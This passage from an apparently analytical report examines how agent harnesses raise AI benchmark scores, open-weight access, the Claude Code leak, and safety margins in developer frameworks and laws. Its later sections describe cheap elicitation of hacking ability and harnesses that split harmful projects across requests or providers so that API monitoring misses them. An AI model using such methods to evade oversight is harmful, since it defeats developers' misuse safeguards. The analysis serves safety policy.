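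They concluded that the published data were not good enough for a forecast. They wanted experiments that apply many enhancements to one fixed model and track its actual scores, without converting the scores into compute. The repeated tests of GPT-4o on SWE-bench are a small, unplanned version of such an experiment.

### Two forecasts for the same models

A year later, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, forecast benchmark scores directly and made separate predictions for simple and advanced harnesses. Their method has two steps:

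```
1. release date → rating:  a straight line through the best models' ratings
                           on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between answers
2. rating → score:         an S-shaped curve from 0% to 100%
```

They tested 17 models in one simple harness with a command line, a Python shell, a file editor, and limits of 50 messages and 2 million tokens. They based the "low-elicitation" forecast on these results and added the best scores from public leaderboards for the "high-elicitation" forecast. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified in the simple harness and 62.2% in the best public harness known to use it.

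| Forecast | Simple harness | Best harnesses |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, January 2026 | 54% | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified reaches 90% | January 2028 | March 2026 |
| Cybench (hacking exercises), January 2026 | 55% | 66% |
| Cybench reaches 90% | June 2027 | December 2026 |

By this forecast, good harnesses were worth 22 months of model progress on SWE-bench Verified and six months on Cybench. Pimpale and colleagues thought the Cybench gap was smaller because people had put much less work into Cybench harnesses. If so, the smaller gap reflects past effort more than how much a harness could improve a model's hacking.

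The simple-harness forecast for SWE-bench Verified was far too low. By July 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 had scored 65% in mini-SWE-agent, which has even fewer tools than the forecast's simple harness, and Gemini 3 Pro later scored 74% in it. The best-harness forecast was somewhat too high. In December 2025, OpenAI reported 80.0% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, its best result so far but 7 points below the forecast. That gap is well within the forecast's uncertainty, since its 95% range for when a model would reach 90% ran from October 2025 to September 2027.

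Pimpale and colleagues had therefore predicted a 33-point advantage for the best harnesses, but those last two scores differ by 6 points. The scores come from different models, so this is only a rough estimate of the advantage. The gap is most likely smaller than predicted because developers trained models to do what the better harnesses had been making them do. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their data came almost entirely from models built before this kind of training, and that progress might be faster as a result. But faster progress alone should have raised both scores. The high forecast may have been too high because it assumed that a perfect score was possible, when some of the benchmark's tasks are faulty.

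### How long a harness keeps its lead

Forecasters can gauge how much a harness matters by counting the days until a new model matches the harness's score by itself. The company Poetiq announced its refinement loop for ARC-AGI-2 on 20 November 2025, according to TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025). The first scores covered only the public puzzles, as The Decoder pointed out, but ARC Prize then verified 54% on the semi-private ones. On 11 December, 21 days after Poetiq's announcement, OpenAI released GPT-5.2 Pro, which scored 54.2% by itself for about half the cost per puzzle. ARC Prize verified both scores, so they are comparable.

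ARC-AGI-3 is harder to date. Symbolica published its score of 36.08% on 25 March 2026, the day the benchmark came out, but the score was for the 25 public games and nobody had verified it. Official scores come from the semi-private games and also involve harnesses. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* lists results from the standard harness and from the Provider Adapter, which keeps a model's reasoning. The date depends on which of these counts as the plain result.

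| Benchmark | Harness result | Model that matched it | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | Poetiq, 54% on semi-private puzzles | GPT-5.2 Pro, 54.2% on semi-private puzzles | 21 days |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | Symbolica, 36.08% on public games | GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% on semi-private games | 121 to 162 days |
| ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI's usual settings | Symbolica, 36.08% on public games | GPT-5.6 Sol, 38.3% on public games | 98 to 128 days |

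In the second row, the lower limit is 24 July, when ARC Prize listed Claude Opus 5 as the best model with 30.16%, and the upper limit is 3 September, when OpenAI released Astra. The scores come from different games, so the comparison could be off in either direction. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones. If Symbolica's score had dropped by the same proportion, it would have been about 21%, and Opus 5 would have ended the lead by 24 July at the latest. The third row uses the same games for both results, but the settings OpenAI uses in its products are part of a harness. The range is 1 to 31 July because OpenAI reported that result in July.

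The leads therefore lasted from three weeks to about five months. Two benchmarks are a very small sample, and both attract a lot of attention from AI companies. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 62.2% in its best harness in the last months of 2024, and Sonnet 4 had passed that score in a minimal harness by July 2025, so that lead was longer but still lasted less than a year.

A harness can add a lot to a model and still hold the lead only briefly. Poetiq's loop added 23 points to Gemini 3 Pro, and that gain is as large now as when it was announced. The loop quickly lost its lead because OpenAI's models improved by even more in a single update, from 17.6% for GPT-5.1 Thinking to 52.9% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. The length of a lead is roughly the harness gain divided by the rate at which new models improve.

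For a forecaster, a steady lead of a few months works like an early look at the next models. If the best harness is always about L months ahead, then

```
score of the best harness today ≈ score of a plain model L months from now
```

and the two trend lines have the same slope. The harness brings each ability forward by L months but doesn't make progress faster. With L at three weeks, someone forecasting for 2028 can ignore harnesses, because every other uncertainty is much larger. Someone asking what will be possible next month can't. With L at two years, as Pimpale and colleagues' SWE-bench forecast almost implied, harnesses need a forecast of their own.

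Harness developers can regain the lead by using the new model themselves. Within weeks of GPT-5.2's release, Poetiq reported scoring 75% with it on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*. ARC Prize (2025) expects AI companies to build general harness improvements into their services, but it expects specialist knowledge and checkers to keep giving outside developers an edge on particular tasks. Their lead might therefore remain short on famous benchmarks and last longer in fields that AI companies pay little attention to.

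A short lead also discourages investment in harnesses. Aschenbrenner expected that fitting early models into a company's work would take so much effort that an AI able to do a remote worker's whole job might arrive first and make it pointless. One customer quoted in OpenAI's announcement had replaced a fragile system of several agents with a single GPT-5.2 agent and a one-line prompt. Rebuilding an elaborate harness every few months costs money, so some companies will wait for the next model.

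### How harness gains can bend a trend line

Most charts of AI progress plot each model's score against its release date, and testers usually measured each model in a harness from about that time. The trend line therefore reflects improvements in both models and harnesses. Lifland and colleagues separate three trends: better enhancements on the same model, better models with the same enhancements, and both improving together. Scaffolding overhang is the first of these. A typical chart shows the combined trend, but readers often take it to show improvement in the models alone.

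GPT-4o's results on SWE-bench Verified show how large the difference can be. It scored 23.2% in SWE-agent, the harness available when it came out in May 2024, and 38.8% in Agentless a few months later. GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 80.0% in December 2025, 19 months after GPT-4o's release. On the log-odds scale, ln(a/(1 − a)), a line through the two models looks like this:

| Score used for GPT-4o | Rise in points | Rise in log-odds per year | Time from 80% to 95% at that rate |
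|---|---|---|---|
| 23.2%, in the harness of its release | 56.8 | 1.63 | 11 to 12 months |
| 38.8%, in the later harness | 41.2 | 1.16 | 16 months |

Over a quarter of the apparent rise, 15.6 of 56.8 points, comes from testing the older model in a worse harness. This is probably a low estimate, because hardly anyone kept improving harnesses for GPT-4o after newer models arrived. Scher gives this as one reason people rarely find out how much an old model could do. Developers replace a flagship version after a few months, so there is little reason to keep working on the old one. Two points are too few for a serious forecast, and faulty tasks may keep any model from reaching 95% on this benchmark, but the same bias affects longer series if old models keep their original scores.

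Pimpale and colleagues' high-elicitation forecast combines results from their own simple harness with leaderboard scores from many other harnesses, and they acknowledge that the harness almost always differs from one data point to the next. If newer models tend to have better harnesses, the fitted curve will be too steep.

The steeper line, which includes harness progress, suits forecasts of how well the best available system will do next year, because next year's models will also have new harnesses. For that purpose, it will mislead only if harness gains slow down, as they have on issue repair. It is the wrong line for estimating how much extra training compute will improve performance. A forecaster who uses the steeper line shouldn't add a further allowance for unhobbling, because the slope already includes harness gains.

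Using one harness for every model can understate progress. On CORE-Bench, Claude Opus 4.5 scored below the older Opus 4.1 in CORE-Agent but far above it in Claude Code. Running every old model in the newest harness can also distort the comparison, because a minimal harness that suits a 2026 model lacks the help that GPT-4 Turbo needed.

The best solution is to run old and new models in both old and new harnesses, at stated budgets, and plot each model's highest score. The chart then shows what each model can do in the best harness known today. Someone would have to repeat the tests as harnesses improve, which is possible only while the old models remain available.

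## Who can use better harnesses: open-weight models and actors with small budgets

An open-weight model stays available as long as anyone keeps a copy, so people can keep building better harnesses for it after its developer stops working on it. Most of these people have far less money and fewer engineers than OpenAI or Anthropic, but a good harness is much easier to get than a good model. A harness is text and code, many developers publish theirs, and copying one takes minutes. Outsiders are more likely to be held back by a weaker model and a limited budget for running it than by lack of a good harness.

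### Acting through code, from 2024 to 2026

Early agents usually picked their actions from a fixed list of tools. In February 2024, Xingyao Wang and colleagues proposed CodeAct, in which the model acts by writing Python code that the harness runs. In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, Xu (2026) counts CodeAct among the work that showed how much the action format affects what an agent can do. By 2025, HAL's generalist harness had every model act by writing code.

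The method reached the ARC-AGI-3 games in March 2026. Fox, Wang and two colleagues entered an agent that searches the game log and runs Python on it, and a copy of the community leaderboard in *OpenClaw leads official ARC-AGI-3 community leaderboard* dates the entry to 13 March. In a contest round that closed on 30 June, first prize went to The Duck, a harness from Tufa Labs that also plays by writing and running Python. ARC Prize (2026) compares it to the "Duke Harness", which is probably Fox and colleagues' agent. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists three related harnesses from the following month, with their scores on the public games:

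| Date | Harness | How it works | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 July | baseline1 | Writes a Python model of the game, checks it and plans with it | 99.0% | $400 |
| 19 July | Retrodict | Logs every frame and tests theories of the rules against the log | 99.9% | $654 |
| 29 July | Tycho | Can have a second agent build a program that simulates the game | 100% | $2,986 |

The general idea took two years to reach this benchmark, and then about four months to become common there. Some of these developers may have arrived at it independently, since GPT-5.5 once wrote a simulator of a game without being prompted. But none of them had to start from nothing, because ARC Prize expects the leading entrants in its contest to publish their code, which entrants in the next round can build on.

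### The leak of Claude Code

On 30 March 2026, Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of its own harness, Claude Code. It had exposed an early version in a similar accident in February 2025, but had otherwise kept the code private. Version 2.1.88 included a source map, a file that turns the compressed code users install back into the code its programmers wrote. A security researcher, Chaofan Shou, found the file and announced it on X. Within hours, people had saved the complete code in several GitHub repositories, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026). *Inside Claude Code* reports that Anthropic withdrew the package, but GitHub users had already copied the code more than 40,000 times.

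The leak exposed about 512,000 lines of code. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that they included the agent's architecture, its connections to tools and the logic that runs its actions. The code also contained signs of unreleased features and an unreleased model. It did not include the weights of any Claude model. Anthropic said that no sensitive customer data or credentials had leaked (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*). Anyone who copied the harness still had to pay for access to Claude or connect a different model.

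Competitors probably gained less than the amount of leaked code suggests. People could already use Claude Code with other companies' models, and Xu says it is commonly used with GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Hu and colleagues' NanoHarness came close to Claude Code without using Anthropic's code, and in METR's tests a simple loop did just as well. Still, the leak let other developers study and reuse solutions from a harness that gets heavy daily use. One security expert told Nolan that the greater concern was what the code might reveal about Anthropic's internal systems.

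### Mingbird and models that run on a laptop

The smallest open-weight models run on an ordinary laptop, but they often do badly in harnesses designed for large ones. *Mingbird* (Wang and Huang, 2026) describes a harness for models with one to nine billion parameters and compares it with three open-source harnesses, using four open-weight models and 18 tasks, for a total of 288 runs. The tasks included fixing a bug, cleaning a dataset and writing a user manual. A program scored each run's files from 0 to 1, giving credit for partly finished work.

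| Harness | 2 billion parameters | 4 billion | 12 billion | 35 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mingbird | 0.821 | 0.876 | 0.906 | 0.941 |
| Goose | 0.271 | 0.801 | 0.772 | 0.679 |
| OpenCode | 0.017 | 0.465 | 0.539 | 0.896 |
| agent-mini | 0.247 | 0.706 | 0.576 | 0.092 |

The smallest model did better in Mingbird than any of the larger ones did in Goose. In the other three harnesses, 53 of the smallest model's 54 runs ended within two minutes, although each was allowed at least 90. It usually stopped without doing the work, so its low scores there show little about whether it was capable of the work.

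Mingbird partly prevents this by checking the working folder whenever the model declares a task finished. If a required file is missing, for example, the harness makes the model continue. Wang and Huang tested these checks on 18 new tasks, with three runs of each. The smallest model averaged 0.861 with all six checks and 0.710 with only one. In another test, they gave every harness a written instruction to look for missing files, but this did not close the gap between Mingbird and the others.

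For the three larger models, Mingbird's lead over the best competing harness was only 0.05 to 0.13, and none of these leads was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The large gain for the smallest model also depends on a weak baseline, because the competing harnesses mainly target large cloud models and Unix-type systems, while Wang and Huang ran everything on Windows. They also wrote both Mingbird and the tasks. However, a second model of about the same size, from the Qwen family, also did much better in Mingbird, scoring 0.779 compared with at most 0.239 in the other harnesses.

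### Small open models in the ARC Prize contest

The ARC-AGI-3 contest on Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions, tests small open models on much harder problems. ARC Prize awarded $37,500 to the three best entries at the end of June 2026. The Duck used Qwen 3.6 27B, while Reki and forge used Gemma-4-31B.

The Duck turns the state of the game into Python variables, which the model explores by writing code. The harness drops the oldest messages to stay within the context window. Reki and forge instead show the model pictures of the board and prompt it for its next actions in a fixed format. They also save the model's reflections on the game.

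The winners didn't gain much from adding complexity. Tufa Labs found that handmade tools made its model play worse, and credited its progress to better base models and the ability to take in images. The developer of forge built a system to propose several actions and choose between them, but forge's best run had it switched off. ARC Prize's announcement gives no scores, so readers can't tell from it how much any of the harnesses added, but it does show that a small team can use these methods with a model it hosts itself. Tufa Labs' account suggests that outsiders still depend heavily on others releasing better weights.

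### Models that write their own harness

A user without programming skills may be able to have the model write the harness. Xu tested this with four models. Each started with a harness of 49 lines that had a command line and a loop, but no compaction and no limits on how long a command could run or how much text it could return. Xu then repeated the following steps five times:

```
1. Run 60 new tasks, 12 from each of five benchmarks,
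   in the current harness.
2. Give the same model the harness code, the full records
   of the runs and their scores.
3. Let it edit the code, within a limit on added lines.
4. Keep the new version if it runs without crashing.
```

The table shows average scores on tasks that the models had not seen while editing. The commercial harness was Claude Code for the GLM models and Codex for the GPT models.

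| Model | 49-line harness | Commercial harness | Harness the model wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 53.75% | 58.88% | 59.01% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.69% | 59.56% | 60.64% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 53.18% | 54.33% | 55.12% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46.47% | 54.77% | 37.24% |

GLM-5.3 gained 5.26 points and matched Claude Code, without help from a stronger model and without a person designing the changes. All four models added compaction, time limits and shorter command output within the first two rounds. They mostly rediscovered standard techniques, which they may have learned about in training. For GPT-5.6 Sol, almost all the gain came from runs that would otherwise have crashed or run out of time. Sol's harness also raised its average on five other benchmarks from 58.46% to 70.93%, mostly because of one search benchmark where the original harness often returned more text than the model could take in.

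GPT-5.6 Luna made its harness worse. Its version of compaction could delete the user's requests, after which the model repeatedly checked its environment until time ran out. Luna attributed the longer runs to repetition and cut the history further, from 480,000 characters to 48,000. Xu's procedure never compared a new version's score with the old one's, so it had no way to reject a worse version. A user with a weak model would do better to copy an existing harness than to have the model revise its own, since Luna gained 8.3 points when run in Codex.

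A stronger model can also write the harness for a weaker one. In *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026), Gemini 4 Carbon rewrote a 142-line harness for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Flash's success rate on new tasks rose from 5% to 40%, and it used less than half as many tokens. The original harness let the history overflow, so it was another weak baseline.

Model-written harnesses don't always work well on other tasks. *TransHarness* (2026) found that a harness that raises scores on the tasks used to develop it can lower them on a new benchmark. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) compared two automatic methods and found that one method's harness lost 3.4 points on SWE-bench Pro, while the other's gained. But in *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026), ten rounds of automatic changes raised a score on Terminal-Bench 2 from 69.7% to 77.0%, and the finished harness also helped models from three other families.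 Users still need automatically scored tests to find out whether a harness helps on new tasks.

### Cost, skill and training

A free harness can still be expensive to run. The July entries on the ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard cost between $400 and $2,986 for one pass through the public games, and developing a harness takes many such runs. Open-weight models make this cheaper. On security exercises that both models could always solve, AISI found that Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per exercise and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, so the same money would pay for about 45 attempts with the open-weight model. The harness can also lower the cost, as Gundlach and colleagues found on HAL.

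Even experienced developers make mistakes that are hard to notice. Mingbird had 625 automated tests when Wang and Huang found four defects the tests had missed. In a separate trial, a safety check rejected any Python program containing the word "format", because that word can also be a command to erase a disk. The average score was 0.167 before they corrected the check and between 0.33 and 0.67 afterwards, so someone who saw only the first score might have blamed the model.

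Small models often can't use the more complex parts of a harness, and Hu and colleagues found the same with weaker models. Mingbird can pass work to subagents, but only if the model has written a plan with at least four unfinished items. In six test runs, the smallest model never wrote such a plan, so no subagent started.

Outsiders may also be at a disadvantage if a developer has trained a model to work in its own harness. One possible remedy is to train the model in several. Le, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents*, tried this with Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. They collected 5,543 runs from four harnesses and trained two versions of the model, which differed in how the training compared rewards between harnesses. They then tested both on SWE-bench Verified:

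| Comparison | Difference in success rate |
|---|---|
| Gain from training, in the four harnesses used | 0.48 and 0.77 points |
| Gain from training, in a fifth harness | −0.03 and 0.13 points |
| Best of the four harnesses compared with the worst | 7.13 points |

The gains in the fifth harness, which was unfamiliar to the model, were not statistically significant. Changing the harness had a much larger effect than the training. But the model solved less than 10% of the tasks in each of the four harnesses, so the result may not apply to stronger models. Moonshot AI varied the harness while training Kimi K3, whose scores differed little between harnesses in Dan and colleagues' tests. The varied training may explain this, but the scores were also close to the maximum, which left little room for differences.

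Dependence on the maker's harness may not be a serious obstacle for the strongest models. GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well in the harness it wrote as in Codex, and GLM-5.3 gained 5 points from Claude Code, another company's harness. Any customer can use the settings that OpenAI's models needed on ARC-AGI-3.

### Small budgets and security exercises

Better harnesses can also help people who want to misuse a model. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl et al., 2025), a study led by Princeton University, measured how much an open-weight model could improve on security exercises with less than $36 of computing (8 hours on one H100, an Nvidia AI chip). The model's success rate started at 58% and rose by more than 40% in relative terms, which implies a rate above 81%. The largest gain came from a method that didn't change the model's weights.

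The test used only 36 exercises, from a competition for high-school students. The higher score counts an exercise as solved if any of several attempts succeeds, while the starting score allows only one attempt. The study therefore gives testers a reason to allow for cheap improvements, but it is weaker evidence that $36 would buy a dangerous ability.

The British government's AISI compared much stronger models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). It found that the best open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. In 2025, the gap had mostly been 6 to 10 months. A simulated attack with a budget of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far than the other two.

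AISI did no special work to get the most out of the open-weight models, and thinks its results slightly underestimate them. The shrinking gap therefore probably comes more from better weights than from better harnesses. Later estimates of the gap are similar. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put GLM-5.3 at 6 to 7 months behind on a different measure. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that Moonshot's newest open-weight model matched a closed model from June on three new simulated networks, and that the gap had stayed about the same.

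### Whether the gap narrows

If everyone gets the same harness, the gap between two models changes only if one of them gains more from it than the other. Xu's averages allow a rough comparison:

| Lead of the stronger model | 49-line harness | Commercial harness | Harness the model wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol over GLM-5.3 | 1.9 points | 0.7 points | 1.6 points |
| GLM-5.3 over GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.6 points | 4.6 points | 3.9 points |
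| GPT-5.6 Sol over GPT-5.6 Luna | 9.2 points | 4.8 points | 23.4 points |

The margins of error are several points, so the changes in the first two rows could be due to chance. These changes are not evidence that better harnesses help the leading closed models more than the leading open-weight ones. The large change in the last row suggests that weak models can fall further behind when each model has to write its own harness. Luna's user can avoid that by copying Codex, which OpenAI publishes as open source.

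Who gains most from a better harness also depends on the task. On Mingbird's fairly routine jobs, a good harness brought a model with 2 billion parameters close to one with 35 billion, because the larger model had little room to improve. In Hu and colleagues' tests on harder, open-ended work, the stronger models gained more. Leading developers also have unreleased models and can afford far more inference, so they can use a published technique in ways that its inventors can't.

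Better harnesses probably narrow the gap on ordinary work and leave it about the same on the hardest tasks. Leading developers no longer have much of an advantage in access to good harnesses, but they still have one in access to the best weights, which in security lasts roughly half a year. Misuse can become easier even if the gap doesn't narrow, because every new technique can raise what an existing open-weight model can do. The model's developer can't withdraw it or monitor its use, which is one reason the rules on releasing weights are contentious.

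## Safety margins and re-testing when later harnesses may add more

A developer can test a new model only in harnesses that already exist, but people will later use it in harnesses that nobody has written yet. If the model is safe to release only because it scores below some dangerous level, a later harness could lift it past that level with no change to the weights. Developers can allow for this by taking precautions before a model reaches the dangerous level, by testing it again after release, or both.

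### Where to set the trigger

Davidson and colleagues propose a safety buffer. The developer tests the model with the best enhancements available, treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do, and starts protective measures at a measured level below the one it considers dangerous. One way to do this is to make the warning level easier to reach. Their example is Anthropic's 2023 rules, which counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in 10% of attempts, and the warning level as reached if the model passed half the tasks. A model that succeeds one time in ten isn't much use to an attacker by itself, but with ten independent attempts and a checker that always recognizes a success, it has a 65% chance of succeeding.

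METR included a similar margin in its example protocol for testing models. It was meant to cover improvements that the developer makes before the next round of tests and those that malicious or reckless outsiders make, particularly if somebody steals the weights.

The following example uses invented numbers to show how to calculate a trigger. Each score is the percentage of tasks the model solves on a test of a dangerous ability. The developer will test the model again in six months.

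```
danger level                                      60%
measured score, best harness today                45%
expected gain from new harnesses in six months     8 points
uncertainty of that gain (standard deviation)      5 points
uncertainty of the measured score                  3 points

combined uncertainty = √(5² + 3²) ≈ 5.8 points
trigger = 60 − 8 − 1.645 × 5.8 ≈ 42%
```

If the errors follow a normal distribution, the factor of 1.645 leaves a 5% chance that a model scoring exactly at the trigger will pass the danger level before the next test. This model scored 45%, and the developer's best guess is that it will reach 53%, which is still safe. But it has about an 11.5% chance of passing the danger level of 60%, and its current score is above the trigger, so the precautions start now.

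More than half of the 18-point margin comes from uncertainty. If the developer knew that the gain would be exactly 8 points, the trigger would rise to 47% and the model could go out with ordinary safeguards. The trigger also depends on how much risk the developer accepts and how soon it will test again:

| Invented case | Expected gain | Uncertainty of the gain | Accepted risk | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
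| Next test in six months | 8 points | 5 points | 5% | 42% |
| Next test in six months | 8 points | 5 points | 20% | 47% |
| Next test in three months | 4 points | 2.5 points | 5% | 50% |
| Open weights, so no later test can change the release | 20 points | 10 points | 5% | 23% |

The expected gain is the weak point of any such calculation. The 8 points in the example match what METR's harness work added to GPT-4 in 2024. But GPT-4o gained almost 16 points on SWE-bench Verified within months of its release, and a gain that large would have taken the invented model just past 60%. Harness gains also tend to come in jumps, so a normal distribution probably understates the chance of large ones.

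### How the companies' frameworks have changed

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, set numbers for most of this. Its buffer was sixfold in effective compute, which combines the amount of training compute with the efficiency of the methods. The table compares that policy with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which was current on 2 December 2026.

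| | Version 1.0 (2023) | Version 2.2 (2025) | Version 3.4 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | 1% of compute | Whatever a realistic attacker could use, including harnesses and fine-tuning | No set standard |
| Margin | Sixfold in effective compute | Room for later improvements, estimated informally | No set margin |
| Repeat assessment | After three months of improvements | After six months of improvements, or a fourfold rise in effective compute | A Risk Report on all public models every three to six months |

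Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer in October 2024 because the science of evaluation was too immature to predict how large the buffer needed to be. It lengthened the interval between tests because testing every three months left its teams too little time to improve their methods. A sixfold buffer may also have been too small. A single technique with a compute-equivalent gain of 5 would use up most of it, at least on the tasks where the technique helps, and most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues surveyed had larger gains.

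The same month, Anthropic published a review of its first year under the policy. Some of its tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. In one area, the tests weren't designed to establish the sixfold buffer. Anthropic judged that it was unlikely to have missed substantial ability. An employee who worked on the policy later said that the tests had missed a significant amount, but that the models were too far below the thresholds for it to matter. The distance to the threshold was in effect serving as the safety margin, and it shrinks as models become more capable.

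Version 2.2 dealt with later harnesses more directly than any other version in the table. Anthropic had to show that a model was unlikely to reach a dangerous threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements", or else treat the model as having crossed the threshold. The six-month rule applied to existing models as well as new ones, and it was based on calendar time because Anthropic could not measure the accumulated gains. If a released model turned out to need safeguards that Anthropic could not supply even temporarily, Anthropic would replace it with a weaker one.

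Version 3.4 instead relies on Risk Reports, which must present evidence about the abilities of every public model. The policy doesn't require Anthropic to rerun old tests in new harnesses. It requires an extra analysis between reports when Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model, or finds that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed. A new harness for a model already on sale doesn't meet either condition by itself, so a large gain could go unexamined for up to six months unless Anthropic chooses to act sooner. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation that models might have stronger covert abilities than the company believes.

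The rewrite also weakened the consequences of a bad result. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first policy committed Anthropic to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Anthropic now argues that if one company paused alone, the least careful developers could set the pace, and it presents most of its strictest standards as recommendations for the whole industry.

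OpenAI and Google DeepMind have made similar changes. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for new tests whenever effective compute had more than doubled. The April 2025 version drops that number. It calls for tests with the best harnesses available at the time, treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, and requires a new assessment if a significant change in how OpenAI offers a model means the old one no longer applies. Google DeepMind's May 2024 Frontier Safety Framework aimed for tests at every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. In February 2025, Google DeepMind replaced these intervals with regular testing and an alert threshold, a score that warns that a model may reach a dangerous level before the next tests.

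The companies have good reason to distrust their old numbers, since nobody can predict harness gains well. But outsiders can check whether a company has kept to a number. Because the policy had set a deadline, Anthropic's 2024 review could report that one round of tests had finished three days late. Without a number, nobody outside a company can easily tell whether it has allowed enough for uncertainty.

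OpenAI may change its framework again. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August 2026 that the company was rewriting it after Astra came close to the Critical threshold for hacking. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, dated 18 August, described the evidence about Astra as preliminary but announced stronger monitoring and security. By 1 September, after further tests, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the threshold. The precautions began before OpenAI was sure, as a safety margin is meant to ensure, though a recent security incident had also prompted them.

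### The European code and the state laws

The most explicit rule on margins is in the safety and security chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Developers can sign the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must include a safety margin when they decide whether a model's risks are acceptable. The margin must allow for improvements in the model's abilities after the assessment and for tests that failed to bring out everything it could do. Signatories' tests must elicit the model's abilities at least as well as likely misusers could, with a harness and tools at least as good as those the developer expects people to use.

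The code also requires signatories to update their report on a model after release if its abilities change materially. Access to new tools or more inference compute can count as such a change. Signatories have to update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. The code doesn't set the size of the safety margin, so two signatories could test the same model, get the same score and reach opposite decisions.

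American state laws leave more to the developer. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one, but the framework only has to explain how they decide which modifications are substantial. The law does not address capability gains from somebody else's harness. Its incident reports may reveal such gains, but only after something has gone wrong.

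New York's RAISE Act originally came closer to addressing this problem. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 required developers to test whether a model could become more dangerous if someone modified it, ran it with more computation or combined it with other software, which would include a harness. Amendments agreed with the governor then replaced much of the bill with requirements modelled on California's. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

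Both laws therefore depend heavily on what the companies' own frameworks contain. GovAI describes those frameworks as a foundation for the two state laws and the EU's rules. If a framework has no margin for later harnesses, a law requiring the developer to follow it doesn't add one.

### Behind an API and in the open

Many models run only on the developer's servers, and customers reach them through an API, a service that accepts text and returns the model's reply. Davidson and colleagues point out that a developer can then use a smaller safety buffer. It can analyse the model's inputs and outputs, notice when somebody has found a dangerous enhancement, and respond by restricting features or limiting how often a customer can call the model. It can also withdraw the model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4 in October 2026. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes safeguards and monitoring that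 continue after release for this reason.

These controls have gaps. A harness can split a harmful project into requests that each look harmless, or send them to several companies' models so that no single developer sees the whole. If re-testing happens every six months, a new harness could be in use for up to six months before the next test. And if somebody steals the weights, the developer loses all of these controls. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy made some allowance for theft, but only for improvements in the months after testing, and a thief could go on improving the model for years.

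The developer of an open-weight model is in that position from the first day. It can run new tests, but it can't recall the copies in response to the results. Its margin has to cover fine-tuning as well as every later harness. METR thought that full access to GPT-4's weights might have allowed substantially stronger results than the limited fine-tuning service it used. Anthropic also warned in version 2.2 that it might be difficult or impossible for a model with released weights to pass tests of its safeguards against misuse, because users could probably remove them easily by fine-tuning. The last row of the invented example therefore has a trigger of 23%, about half the trigger for the same model behind an API.

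One argument for a smaller margin on open-weight models is that it may only need to cover the period until an equally capable model is freely available, not the model's whole life. That period could be short, since new open-weight models appear every few months. The argument is sound for a developer well behind the best open models. It is much weaker for the leading developer, whose release makes the ability freely available, and if every developer relies on it, none will apply a margin.

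### Rules based on training compute

Lawmakers often use training compute to decide which models a rule covers, because developers can count it before any test. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. Adding a harness does not increase the compute counted under either law.

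Suppose a developer trains a model with 3 × 10^25 operations, and someone later writes a harness with a compute-equivalent gain of 5 on some dangerous task. On that task, the model now performs like one trained with

```
5 × 3 × 10^25 = 1.5 × 10^26 operations
```

which would be above California's line. The law still counts 3 × 10^25, and the model stays outside it. The author of the harness has trained nothing, so the law doesn't cover that person either. European guidelines have a similar gap. They generally treat someone who modifies a model as the provider of a new one only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute.

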